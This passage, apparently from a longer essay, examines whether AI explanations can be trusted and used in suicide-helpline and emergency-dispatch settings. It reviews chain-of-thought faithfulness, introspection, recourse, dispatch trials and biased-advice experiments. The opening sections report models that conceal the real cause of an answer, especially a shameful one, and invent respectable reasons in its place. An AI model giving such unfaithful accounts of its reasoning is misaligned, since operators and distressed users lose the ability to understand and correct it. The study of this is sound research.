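The source of a hint also affects how often models disclose its influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's preferences, such as political ones, either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had fetched, such as emails or notes. All 15 models stated less often that they were tailoring their answer when the same wording came through the tool. They also stated it less often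 when they had to infer the preference from raw material. ChatGPT's safety summaries likewise reach the model from outside the current message. Gema and colleagues did not test anything of that kind, but their results give some reason to expect that a chatbot's reasoning would leave out a summary that had made the chatbot more cautious.

### Asking "why" afterwards

Most of these studies examine reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Hao and colleagues asked for an explanation afterwards, which is closer to Leila's situation. They asked three open-weight models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, which almost always included Einstein. They then inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning that told it to leave him out, and the model continued as if it had generated the sentence itself. Across 50 such lists, the expected item appeared in between 7%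 and 44% of answers, down from over 99%.

The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?"

| Model | Gave the real reason when it was mild | Gave the real reason when it was extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 70.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 35.3% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.2% | 1.0% |

One mild reason was that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and the extreme reason was hatred of humans. When the models did not give the real reason, they invented respectable ones, such as wanting a wider range of scientific fields.

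The exact rates are uncertain. Hao and colleagues write that they asked the question when the item was missing, but they also report follow-ups for all 30,000 answers that came after an inserted sentence, including many in which DeepSeek-R1 had kept the item. If DeepSeek-R1's rates include those answers, the rates are too low. The difference between the columns is more informative. Models were less likely to give the real reason when it was shameful, and an operator looking for faults in a crisis chatbot would most need to know about such reasons.

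Hint experiments have a weakness, because failing to mention a hint does not make the rest of an explanation false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate unfaithfulness, and that a faithful account need not describe every calculation. But they require it to include the causes that mattered, and a hint that changed the answer is one of them. They add that even a model that always mentions hints could leave out other causes.

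Researchers traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. Barez and colleagues report that the model combined an ordinary calculation with a shortcut like a memorised table of approximate sums. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the standard school method. The answer was right and the method it described works, but the explanation left out part of what the model had done.

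### Predicting what the model will do next

If an explanation is faithful, reading it should help people predict what the model will do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model made a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. Other language models then predicted its decision about a second case that differed in at most two details, first without the explanation and then with it. The 7,000 pairs of cases came mostly from real records.

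They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivered:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain, and Acc is the share of correct predictions. If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% of the time with it, the explanation adds 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the gain is 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%.

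These explanations therefore contain real information about how the models decide, though hint experiments alone might lead people to doubt it. An earlier study, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), had concluded that people cannot generally trust such explanations because their faithfulness varied so much with the model and the task. Mayne and colleagues also found large differences between tasks, with an average gain of 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. Decisions about someone in crisis may well be more like the dilemmas.

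Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor got the second case wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on and gave a principle of not taking active measures as its reason. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from another family's model that had made the same decision. The model's own explanation still improved predictions more, but only slightly. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with another model's. Across the model families, explanations from another family's model gave roughly nine tenths of the benefit. Most of the information in these explanations is apparently what another capable model would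 have guessed.

The study has two limits that matter for crisis work. Its predictors were language models, so the study does not show that people would make better predictions, let alone frightened people. The gain is also an average, and Leila cannot tell whether the one explanation she has is among the misleading ones.

### Reports of internal states

The slight advantage of a model's own explanations raises the possibility that models have some access to their own workings. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this at Anthropic by inserting the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capitals, into a running model and asking whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so before the concept had affected any visible text, so they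 could not have inferred it from their own output. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the models often add details that nobody can verify.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also found evidence that changes to a model's hidden states cause changes in its reports. Other researchers accept the effect but doubt that it amounts to introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed a model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection here too, which suggests that they were responding to something unusual but could not tell where it came from.

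Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered a model's internal activity while it processed one of nine sentences, then asked it which one. The fully trained model was right 89.6% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing, but its score fell to 37.7% when the alteration was made at a different place in the model. A very simple program could also identify the altered sentence from the model's internal activity, and it did better than chance even on an untrained model. Because the information was so easy to extract, success at this task need not mean that a model can report on the rest of its computation.

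A language model can sometimes identify an artificially inserted concept, but that ability falls far short of identifying which words led it to offer a helpline number. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed on whether models have privileged access to their own states.

### Using an explanation as an argument

Herrewijnen and colleagues think self-explanations are highly plausible and potentially very useful for deciding what to do, but that their faithfulness is questionable. They give three reasons for doubt: a model has no access to the process that generated its output, asking for an explanation may itself change the decision, and models tend to produce flattering or made-up answers. The experiments on internal states suggest the first reason is slightly overstated, since some models sometimes have a little access.

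They then claim that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", but also that people should evaluate self-explanations as arguments instead of treating them as faithful accounts of a model's reasoning. These claims are hard to reconcile. If self-explanations are often unfaithful and nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one, it is unclear how they can be so useful.

The answer seems to depend on what the person wants to do. Suppose the chatbot reminds Leila that she wrote she couldn't do this any more, and tells her that people who feel that way often find it helps to talk to someone and that the line is open all night. She can sensibly call even if the chatbot really gave her the number because her message was missing capital letters. The chatbot has given her a justification for calling, which is all she needs to decide whether to call.

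Now suppose Leila was only complaining about her dissertation and wants to avoid getting the number next time. If she believes her phrase was the cause, when it was really the lower case, she will change her words, type them in lower case and get the number again. The first claim is right about actions like this, which depend on the real cause, but not about every action.

Treating an explanation as an argument also has a weakness, because checking what an argument includes does not reveal what it leaves out. The chatbot might tell someone that they needn't call tonight because they have friends nearby and plans for the weekend. Both reasons could be true, but the argument leaves out the person's earlier message about avoiding those friends. A faithful explanation would at least have shown that the earlier message did not affect the chatbot's advice.

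Herrewijnen and colleagues also suggest using language models to put the results of more faithful methods into plain words. An operator could test whether a classifier's score falls when a phrase is removed, then have a language model state the result in a sentence. The researchers would add a step to check that sentence, because the model might exaggerate the result or invent a cause.

### Who can check the argument

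Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a model that sets out the evidence for and against several diagnoses for a doctor, who then decides. A helpline could similarly have a model list the passages in a conversation that point towards danger and those that point away from it. A counsellor has the training to judge such a list and, if there is time, can read the conversation for anything missing.

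Someone alone with a chatbot at night is in a much weaker position. Pendse and colleagues review research showing that distress makes it harder to take in and reflect on new information. Acute distress can also make people quicker to accept information as fact and follow it as an instruction, especially when it seems to come from an authority. In one study they cite, a user called a chatbot's advice "pure science".

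A person in distress is still the best judge of what they meant. Only Leila knows whether "this" meant her dissertation or her life, so a good reply would state how the chatbot had interpreted her message and invite her to correct it. She is less able to judge whether the chatbot's conclusion follows. A friend could help with that, but only if she shows them the conversation.

The harm a bad argument can do also depends on what it recommends. Leila loses a few minutes if a chatbot gives her a bad argument for calling a helpline, but the result could be far worse if it gives her a bad argument that she has no need to call. A chatbot can therefore offer reasons for seeking help without anyone else checking them, but it should not rely on a distressed person to check its reasons for going without help.

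### Comparison with people

People's accounts of their own reasons are not reliable either. In experiments Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that demonstrably had not caused their choices. The two psychologists thought that people often explain their choices with common-sense theories about why anyone would act that way, much as an observer might. A counsellor who explains why one caller worried her more than another may be doing the same.

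Pendse and colleagues want chatbots that support people in severe distress to be easier to understand than chatbots in general use, though they acknowledge that mental health care is often opaque and that hospitals sometimes detain people who have little idea why. Some would call it unfair to demand more of a chatbot than of a counsellor. Jongepier and Keymolen hold that a doctor who gives no reasons wrongs a patient as much as a computer that gives none, which also suggests a single standard. But Pendse and colleagues take their proposals from good human practice, such as a therapist explaining at the outset what she can and cannot do, so they are mostly asking chatbots to match good care.

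It seems reasonable to expect evidence from a chatbot's operator that nobody would expect from a counsellor. A counsellor's mistaken account of her reasons affects the people she talks to, whereas a fault in a popular chatbot can affect thousands of conversations in a night. The operator can also repeat a test in a way that is impossible with a counsellor, who would remember the caller. For example, the operator can run Leila's message fifty times as she wrote it, fifty times with capital letters and fifty times with a different phrase, and count how often the helpline number appears. The repetition is necessary because, as Herrewijnen and colleagues point out, a model's output can vary between runs and can change when someone removes a comma.

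## Explanations that can be acted on in time

When a chatbot gives someone a helpline number, its operator can rerun the person's message 150 times to find out why, but the person has to decide that night whether to call. For that person, the value of an explanation lies in its actionability, meaning how far it enables them to do something that serves their purpose.

A helpline that moves Ruth up its queue because of her message might tell her that she scored 86 against a threshold of 80. This explanation is accurate and clear, but she can't act on it. If the helpline adds that she is now second in the queue and that a counsellor should answer within four minutes, she can decide whether to stay on the line.

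Accuracy still matters because people also act on false explanations. Leila would be doing so if she changed her words when her lower-case typing had actually triggered the helpline number.

Recourse, a way to change, challenge or undo a decision, is also a separate matter. A complaints form gives people recourse, but it is little use to a caller who doesn't know that software ranked her. Ruth can act on her expected waiting time even though she can't change the queue.

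### What doctors and teachers would do with an explanation

Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, interviewed nine doctors and five computer science teachers about what they would want to know from an AI system and what they would do with the information. The doctors imagined a system that recommends drug doses, and the teachers imagined one that places students in courses. Each talked through a decision while looking at a static mock screen.

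The researchers sorted the answers into 12 kinds of information under four themes. The right-hand column below adds an example for a helpline counsellor who receives a flag.

| Theme | What the doctors and teachers wanted to know | What a counsellor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The variables behind it; how other inputs would change the outcome | Which passage raised the score? |
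| How the model was made | Its specification and accuracy; its creators' assumptions; its data | How often are flags like this right? |
| The user's surroundings | Trusted references; people's qualifications; other users' experiences; relationships with other users | Has a colleague already talked to this person? |
| Accountability | How to get help with the system; consequences for the user; consequences for others | Whom do I tell if the flag is wrong? |

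Mansi and colleagues linked this information to 60 actions. Thirteen take place within the system, such as opening a patient's record, and 17 in the world, such as phoning a pharmacist. The other 30 are changes of mind, such as noticing an option or deciding how far to trust the system. Changes of mind came up 2,190 times in the interviews, compared with 200 for actions within the system and 270 for actions in the world.

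Counting a change of mind as an action is reasonable up to a point. One doctor would have used information about the model's variables to think of alternatives for a patient who had not tolerated a drug, and that might well change the prescription. But another doctor would have used the same kind of information to decide to trust the application more. More trust helps the doctor only if the system deserves it, and a false explanation can increase trust as easily as a true one. A developer who counts extra trust as success will therefore end up rewarding explanations for being plausible, whether or not they are true.

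None of the 14 people was in distress, and none was the patient or student the decision concerned. They also described what they would do in an imagined case, without time pressure. One doctor thought 20 minutes would be an acceptable wait for an answer to a medical question about the system, which is far too long for an emergency call. The catalogue is therefore a better guide to what counsellors and reviewers need than to what callers need.

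Its method could still help with callers. Mansi and colleagues want developers to write down which action each piece of information should make possible, then check whether people take that action. A helpline would find it hard to name an action that "Your message scored 86" makes possible.

### Recourse and the suicide-risk flag

Computer scientists use "recourse" in a narrower, mathematical sense. The counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed may call for changes that are beyond anyone's power. A refused borrower can't become ten years older. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2019), Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu therefore restricted the search to changes the person can make, and looked for the one that costs the person least:

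$$\min_{a \in A(x)} \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = \text{approved}$$

Here *x* stands for the person's current details, *a* for a change to them, *A*(*x*) for the changes open to that person, and *f* for the model.

Suppose the borrower would get the loan if she earned £15,000 more, paid off a £2,000 card debt, or were ten years older. The search excludes her age and will probably select the card debt as the smallest change. This is good advice because she wants the loan, she has time to pay off the card, and doing so makes her a safer borrower as well as improving her score.

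A suicide-risk flag has none of these properties. With the two-feature classifier described earlier, the easiest way for the caller to avoid the flag would have been to say less, by leaving out either her phrase of hopelessness or her reference to time. That would have removed the flag without reducing the danger. Recourse advice of this kind would teach people to keep quiet with the service that needs to know how they are.

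Some people have good reasons to want a flag reversed. Leila may only have been complaining about her dissertation, and another user may fear that a flag will bring the police to the door. Leila needs a chance to say what she meant, which corrects the reading without hiding anything. The other user objects to what happens after a flag, so the operator should reconsider that response or agree on it with the user beforehand. Coaching the user to avoid flags would prevent a police visit but also keep them from getting help.

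Once an alert has gone out, no change to the message can undo it. The person then needs recourse in the ordinary sense. Pendse and colleagues point to health insurance, where a patient whose insurer refuses to pay can appeal to the company and then ask for an independent review. Similarly, a user whose sister received a mistaken alert could ask someone outside the company to reread the conversation. The user could make a much better case if she knew which passage had set off the alert.

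### The Copenhagen trial

The best measurements of what people do with an AI alert during an emergency come from a Copenhagen trial that Hildt uses as an example. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested software that listened to calls to the 112 emergency number. In a cardiac arrest the heart stops beating, so the caller is always somebody else. A dispatcher who recognises the arrest can coach the caller through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR) until the ambulance arrives.

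From September 2018 to the end of 2019, the software recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the trial randomly assigned the call to one of two groups. In one group, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. In the other, the software recorded the time but showed no alert.

Amann, Vetter and colleagues note in *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) that the alert did not identify which part of the conversation had triggered it or give a level of confidence. Under the protocol, the dispatcher was to ask the caller again whether the patient was conscious and breathing, and could then disregard the alert.

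| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed cardiac arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Arrests the dispatcher recognised | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time from start of call to alert | 1.39 minutes | 1.33 minutes |
| Average time from start of call to recognition | 1.71 minutes | 1.70 minutes |
| Time from alert to recognition | 20 seconds | 22 seconds |
| Calls in which the dispatcher began CPR instructions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

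The difference of 2.6 percentage points in recognition could easily be due to chance (P = .15). Dispatchers recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after an alert they could see and about 22 seconds after one they couldn't, so seeing the alert hardly sped them up.

The trial does not rule out a modest benefit. Blomberg and colleagues chose its size by assuming that the software would recognise 10 percentage points more arrests than the dispatchers did. But dispatchers without alerts missed only 9.5% of the arrests in the trial, so recognition could not have risen by 10 points even if dispatchers had followed every alert. The trial included only arrests that the software had detected, which were probably also easier for people to recognise. Across all the calls it processed, the software detected 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%. A rough calculation from the published counts puts the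 true effect of the alert between a 2-point fall in recognition and a 7-point rise.

The same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, so they may have learned from the alerts and done better on the calls without them. Blomberg and colleagues also wrote that, in hindsight, they should have given the dispatchers more training.

Most alerts were false. In the group with visible alerts, 2,122 of the 2,581 calls (82%) were not cardiac arrests. Acting on every alert would have caught the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed in that group. But the researchers estimated that treating every alert in both groups as a cardiac arrest would have meant sending 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%.

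Amann and colleagues, who include two of the trial's researchers, share Hildt's suspicion that the lack of explanations put dispatchers off. But neither group in the trial received explanations, so the results can't show whether this is true.

### Trials since Copenhagen

A Swedish trial had a somewhat better result. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied 1,245 situations in which at least two low-priority patients were waiting for the same ambulance. In a randomly chosen group of these, the dispatcher's screen marked the patient with the highest risk score. The ambulance crew's first measurements, such as pulse and temperature, later showed which patient had been sicker.

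Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the sicker patient in 68.3% of situations with the tool and 62.5% without it. Choosing at random would have been right 55.7% of the time, which is more than half because the researchers counted ties as correct. The difference between having the tool and not having it was barely statistically significant (P = 0.047), and the researchers warn that it can lose significance if they repeat their estimates of missing measurements with different random numbers.

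Unlike the Copenhagen alert, the tool also showed how confident it was, with a red mark for high confidence and an orange mark for low. The marked patient was the sicker one in 78.5% of the red cases and 67.4% of the orange ones, so the colour should have affected how far dispatchers relied on the tool. But they followed red marks 81.7% of the time and orange marks 80.3% of the time, so they apparently did not use this information.

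The Swedish tool identified which patient to send the ambulance to, whereas the Copenhagen alert only raised a suspicion. The Swedish dispatchers also had minutes to decide, and used that time to consult the nurses who had taken the calls. They could click for more details of the risk assessment, but everyone with the tool had this option, so the trial can't show what effect the details had.

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found 18 studies of AI in emergency dispatch published up to August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, evidently the Danish and Swedish ones. Lee and colleagues rated one at high risk of bias, had some concerns about the other, and concluded that together they showed no consistent improvement.

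According to The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?*, a Canadian study will use software that shows call-takers how likely a cardiac arrest is and why, based on phrases such as "making strange sounds". Several call centres will alternate between periods with the software and periods of ordinary call-taking. If recognition improves, the researchers will know that the software helped, but they won't be able to separate the effect of the reasons from that of the alert. They could if they added periods in which call-takers see the alert alone.

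### A reason, a hit rate or an instruction

Judging by the Copenhagen figures, an explanation must be very short to help a dispatcher recognise an arrest sooner. On average, the alert came 20 seconds before the dispatcher recognised the arrest anyway, although in some recorded calls the software was minutes ahead. Someone reading quietly could get through about 80 words in 20 seconds, but a dispatcher who is typing and listening to a frightened caller can manage far fewer.

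Dispatchers are also often under pressure to finish calls quickly. In *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls* (2024), Norwegian dispatchers reported that a heavy workload and a target of answering 90% of calls within ten seconds made them feel they had to keep calls short, so they gathered less information. An explanation that took time to read would leave them even less time to ask questions.

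A short reason might be "Caller said he is making strange sounds." The dispatcher can compare this with what she has just heard, and may realise that she mistook the sounds for breathing. However, the reason helps her judge the alert only if true and false alerts tend to have different triggers. If callers describe fainting in similar words, the reason will look equally convincing whether the alert is true or false. The reason must also be what actually triggered the alert. If the software highlights a trivial word instead, the dispatcher may dismiss a real cardiac arrest.

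In Copenhagen, the hit rate, or the share of alerts that were right, was about 18%. Only 0.7% of all the calls the software processed were cardiac arrests, so an alert raised the probability of cardiac arrest from less than 1 in 100 to about 18 in 100. That is more than enough to justify another question, though a dispatcher could easily take an 18% hit rate as grounds for ignoring alerts. The hit rate is the same for every alert, so dispatchers can learn it in training and don't need to read it during a call. A confidence level that varied from call to call would have to appear on the screen, and the Swedish result gives some reason to doubt that dispatchers would use it.

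An instruction might be "Ask again: is he awake, and is he breathing normally?" It takes a few seconds to read and makes sense whether the alert is right or wrong, because the caller's answer is new evidence. The word "normally" is important because about a quarter of people in cardiac arrest gasp or gurgle, and these sounds account for up to half of all missed cases, according to The Ottawa Hospital.

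The question would also take little time. If it took ten seconds, asking it after all 2,581 alerts would have used about seven hours of dispatchers' time over 16 months. Dispatchers missed 22 arrests despite an alert, and asking the question might have revealed some of them.

It therefore seems best to use the 20 seconds for an instruction, teach dispatchers the hit rate beforehand, and make the reason available to anyone who has time to look. The main doubt is that Copenhagen's protocol already called for this question, and the alerts still made little difference. Showing the question on the screen might not help unless dispatchers also practised using it.

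No trial has compared the three options. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medicine* (2023) takes a similar view, arguing from general considerations that emergencies leave little time for detailed explanation and that outputs should be meaningful and straightforward.

Some developers have gone further and let AI instruct the bystander directly. UC San Diego's *AI Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes a comparison in which CPR instructions from an AI system called ChatCPR were better than those dispatchers gave in 12 real emergency calls. A bystander has no use for the system's reasons during an emergency, but a test on 12 past calls can't show whether frightened people would follow its instructions correctly.

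### Taking in information while distressed

A caller to a suicide helpline is not a trained dispatcher, and may be less able than usual to understand even a short message. Research that Pendse and colleagues review suggests several ways this can happen, apart from the general difficulty of taking in new information:

- Distressed people may see more threats around them and interpret neutral information as negative or as being about themselves. "Our system flagged your message" could then feel like an accusation.
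- They may jump to conclusions from limited information or fall back on habit. A partial explanation could be worse than none if the reader fills in the rest with a fear.
- Their sense of time may change. A promise that someone will answer "soon" may be harder to bear than a time on the clock.

People in distress tend to take advice as an order, which helps when the advice is "Stay on the line" but is dangerous when the advice is wrong for them, as "Tell your family how you feel" would be for someone who is afraid of their family. A chatbot usually can't know about that fear, but it can suggest a step that is safe for almost anyone, such as talking to a counsellor, and ask whether there is someone the person trusts before suggesting anyone in particular.

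The evidence behind these points is indirect. The research on time perception concerns depression, and that on jumping to conclusions concerns delusional thinking. Pendse and colleagues cite two studies on the influence of authority, one of anxious patients and one of American special operations soldiers under the stress of interrogation. No single person is likely to show all these effects, and these studies did not test AI explanations on people in a suicidal crisis. They are good reasons for keeping messages short and checking that people understand them, but a helpline can't use them to work out how many words a caller can manage.

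Giving no reason at all also has drawbacks. Pendse and colleagues describe users who felt shocked and rejected when a chatbot's safety mechanism cut them off, particularly when they could not see why one topic was forbidden and another allowed. A sentence such as "I can't help with that, but I do want you to be safe, and a counsellor can talk with you now" gives some of the reason and a next step. It might soften the rejection even if the reader takes in only the second half.

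### What each reader could use

During the crisis, the affected person needs to know what to do next and what will happen. Ruth's helpline could write: "You are second in the queue. A counsellor should answer by 9.40. If you are in danger before then, call the emergency number." If the conversation may go to human reviewers, the person also needs to know that, because it affects what they choose to write. If the classifier misreads them, they should be able to correct it in a few words without understanding how it works. The fuller explanation, including the passage that raised the score, can wait until they feel able to read it and have a decision to make, such as whether to keep a trusted contact or complain.

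Trained responders can use more, but how much depends on their time. A dispatcher needs a question to ask. A helpline counsellor about to open a chat could use the passage that raised the score, since it shows her where to start reading. She may need help deciding what to write more than an explanation of why the software flagged the person. *Content-Based Recommender Support System for Counselors in a Suicide Prevention Chat Helpline* (Salmi, Mérelle and colleagues, 2021) describes a tool that shows counsellors similar moments from earlier chats when they are stuck for a reply. The tool doesn't explain a risk score, but it gives the counsellor something to try. OpenAI's reviewers, who aim to decide in under an hour, have time to read around the flagged passage and should do so, because the words that raised the score may mean something else in context.

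OpenAI already gives the friend or relative who receives an alert advice on how to start a conversation. Including the time of the worrying chat would help them judge how soon to start it. A brother who reads that his sister's chat took place 20 minutes ago has a reason to call her at once, and the alert could include the time without repeating anything she wrote.

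## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Even when a counsellor has time to read an explanation, it may not improve her decision. It may even make the decision worse, by persuading her to follow bad advice she would otherwise have rejected. She needs to follow the system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which is called appropriate reliance.

### More agreement, same accuracy

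Suppose software at Ruth's helpline advises counsellors on whether a message needs an urgent reply. In an invented trial, counsellors handle 100 messages with the advice alone and 100 similar messages with the advice and an explanation. In each batch, the advice is right for 70 messages and wrong for the other 30.

| | Advice right (70 messages) | Advice wrong (30 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Counsellor follows it | Appropriate: 56 without explanations, 63 with | Over-reliance: 12 without, 19 with |
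| Counsellor rejects it | Under-reliance: 14 without, 7 with | Appropriate: 18 without, 11 with |

Counsellors agree with the AI's advice on 68 messages without explanations and 82 with them. But they decide correctly on 74 messages in both batches, because the explanations lead them to follow seven more pieces of right advice and seven more pieces of wrong advice. A manager who counted only agreement would wrongly conclude that the explanations had improved the counsellors' decisions.

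Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, illustrate a drawback of judging reliance by results with two loan applicants whose details are identical. An AI system predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. By the usual definition, the lender was right to follow the advice for one applicant and wrong to follow it for the other, although nobody could have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether people follow the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would.

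That accounts for luck, but in crisis work the harm from each mistake also matters. In the Copenhagen trial, for example, an extra question was worth asking even though most alerts were false.

### Police or medical help

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested how people respond to AI advice about mental health emergencies. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada, and 516 non-experts through social media and university email lists. Participants read summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in distress, and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

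The researchers randomly varied whether the summary of each emergency described the man as white or African-American, and whether it described him as Muslim or did not mention religion.

One group received no AI advice. The other four received advice from either a biased or an unbiased language model. The advice was worded either as a recommendation of what to do ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag that only named a risk ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). To create the biased model, the researchers trained GPT-2, a model from 2019, on 2,000 short example sentences. The trained model suggested police help much more often for African-American and Muslim men.

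The results are odds ratios, where 1 means equal treatment. If participants would call the police for 40% of white men, the odds are 2 to 3. An odds ratio of 1.5 for African-American men would raise those odds to 1 to 1, so participants would call the police for 50% of them.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI advice | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American men | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
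| Clinicians: Muslim men | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American men | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim men | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. Participants showed no clear bias when deciding without a model. Their decisions became biased when they saw a biased model's recommendations, but not detectably when they saw only a risk flag. Clinical experience did not obviously protect them.

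Adam and colleagues also measured how closely people followed the advice. A recommendation to call the police multiplied participants' odds of calling by 2.7 to 3.8, whether or not the model was biased. Flags from the biased model had no detectable effect on clinicians or non-experts. Flags from the unbiased model multiplied clinicians' odds of calling by 1.57 but had no clear effect on non-experts.

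The non-experts therefore seem to have stayed fair by ignoring all the flags, good and bad. Only the clinicians seem to have distinguished between the two, and the evidence for that is weak. A rough calculation from the published intervals puts the difference between their responses to the two models at the edge of statistical significance. Adam and colleagues suggest this difference arose because the biased model called for the police more often overall, which clinicians may have found unreasonable.

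A similar calculation comparing the two wordings shows a clear difference for Muslim men, but the difference for African-American men could be due to chance. The summaries also stated race and religion outright, which may have made participants more guarded. A name or an accent might have brought out biases that the experiment missed.

The experiment tested wording, not explanation, because neither wording gave a reason for expecting violence. The model's age matters little to the result, since participants saw only one line of its output and the researchers had introduced the bias themselves. But a current model could add a fluent paragraph of reasons to either wording. Later experiments have tested such reasons, though on tasks very different from answering a crisis line.

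The result is also a reason to be cautious about instructions, which seemed the best use of a dispatcher's 20 seconds. An unnecessary question about breathing takes a few seconds, but a dispatcher who follows a mistaken instruction to call the police sends them where they aren't needed.

### Heatmaps for doctors

Regulators have hoped that explanations would help clinicians notice when a model is flawed. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. For six of the patients, they also saw an AI model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from a deliberately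 biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps that coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model's predictions.

| | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model, prediction alone | +2.9 percentage points |
| Ordinary model, with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, prediction alone | −11.3 |
| Biased model, with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps may have recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy that clinicians lost with the biased model, but the confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so they may have had no effect. Even a gain of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without any AI.

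The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. The heatmaps made the fault visible, but to benefit from them a clinician had to realise that bone density is not evidence of pneumonia and then disregard the prediction.

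Heatmaps did little to improve neurosurgeons' decisions either. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most still in training, and 29 finished the study. Each looked at 25 brain scans and decided whether the tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive kind of glioma, or a lower-grade one. For every scan, they first answered without the AI, then saw its prediction and could change their answer, then saw a heatmap and could change it again.

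The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction significantly improved accuracy, but the further gain from the heatmap could easily be due to chance (P = 0.35). The AI was correct on 88.0% of these scans, so the surgeons would have done about as well by copying it.

Jin and colleagues chose this heatmap method after comparing 16 methods, because it most truthfully reflected how the AI reached its predictions. They think it failed because it showed which areas influenced the AI's prediction without describing any clinical feature that could help a doctor recognise a wrong one. The order of the steps may also have mattered, since the surgeons had already answered twice before seeing a heatmap and may have been reluctant to change their minds again.

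Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, report that 31% of the changes the surgeons made because of the heatmaps were wrong. There were only two possible answers, so the other 69% must have corrected a mistake. Together with the accuracy figures, this suggests that the heatmaps changed only about 2 in every 100 judgements.

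Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They counted 23 of the 34 studies that measured decisions directly as showing a benefit. That count seems too high, because their examples of a benefit include the neurosurgeons' rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, nearly all of which came from the prediction rather than the explanation. They also rated about 60% of the studies as having a high risk of bias, often because very few clinicians took part.

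Some of the better studies reviewed are discouraging. In one, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. In another, with 28 clinicians, more detailed explanations made diagnoses less accurate. Only six of the reviewed studies directly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong advice, and only two found that they did.

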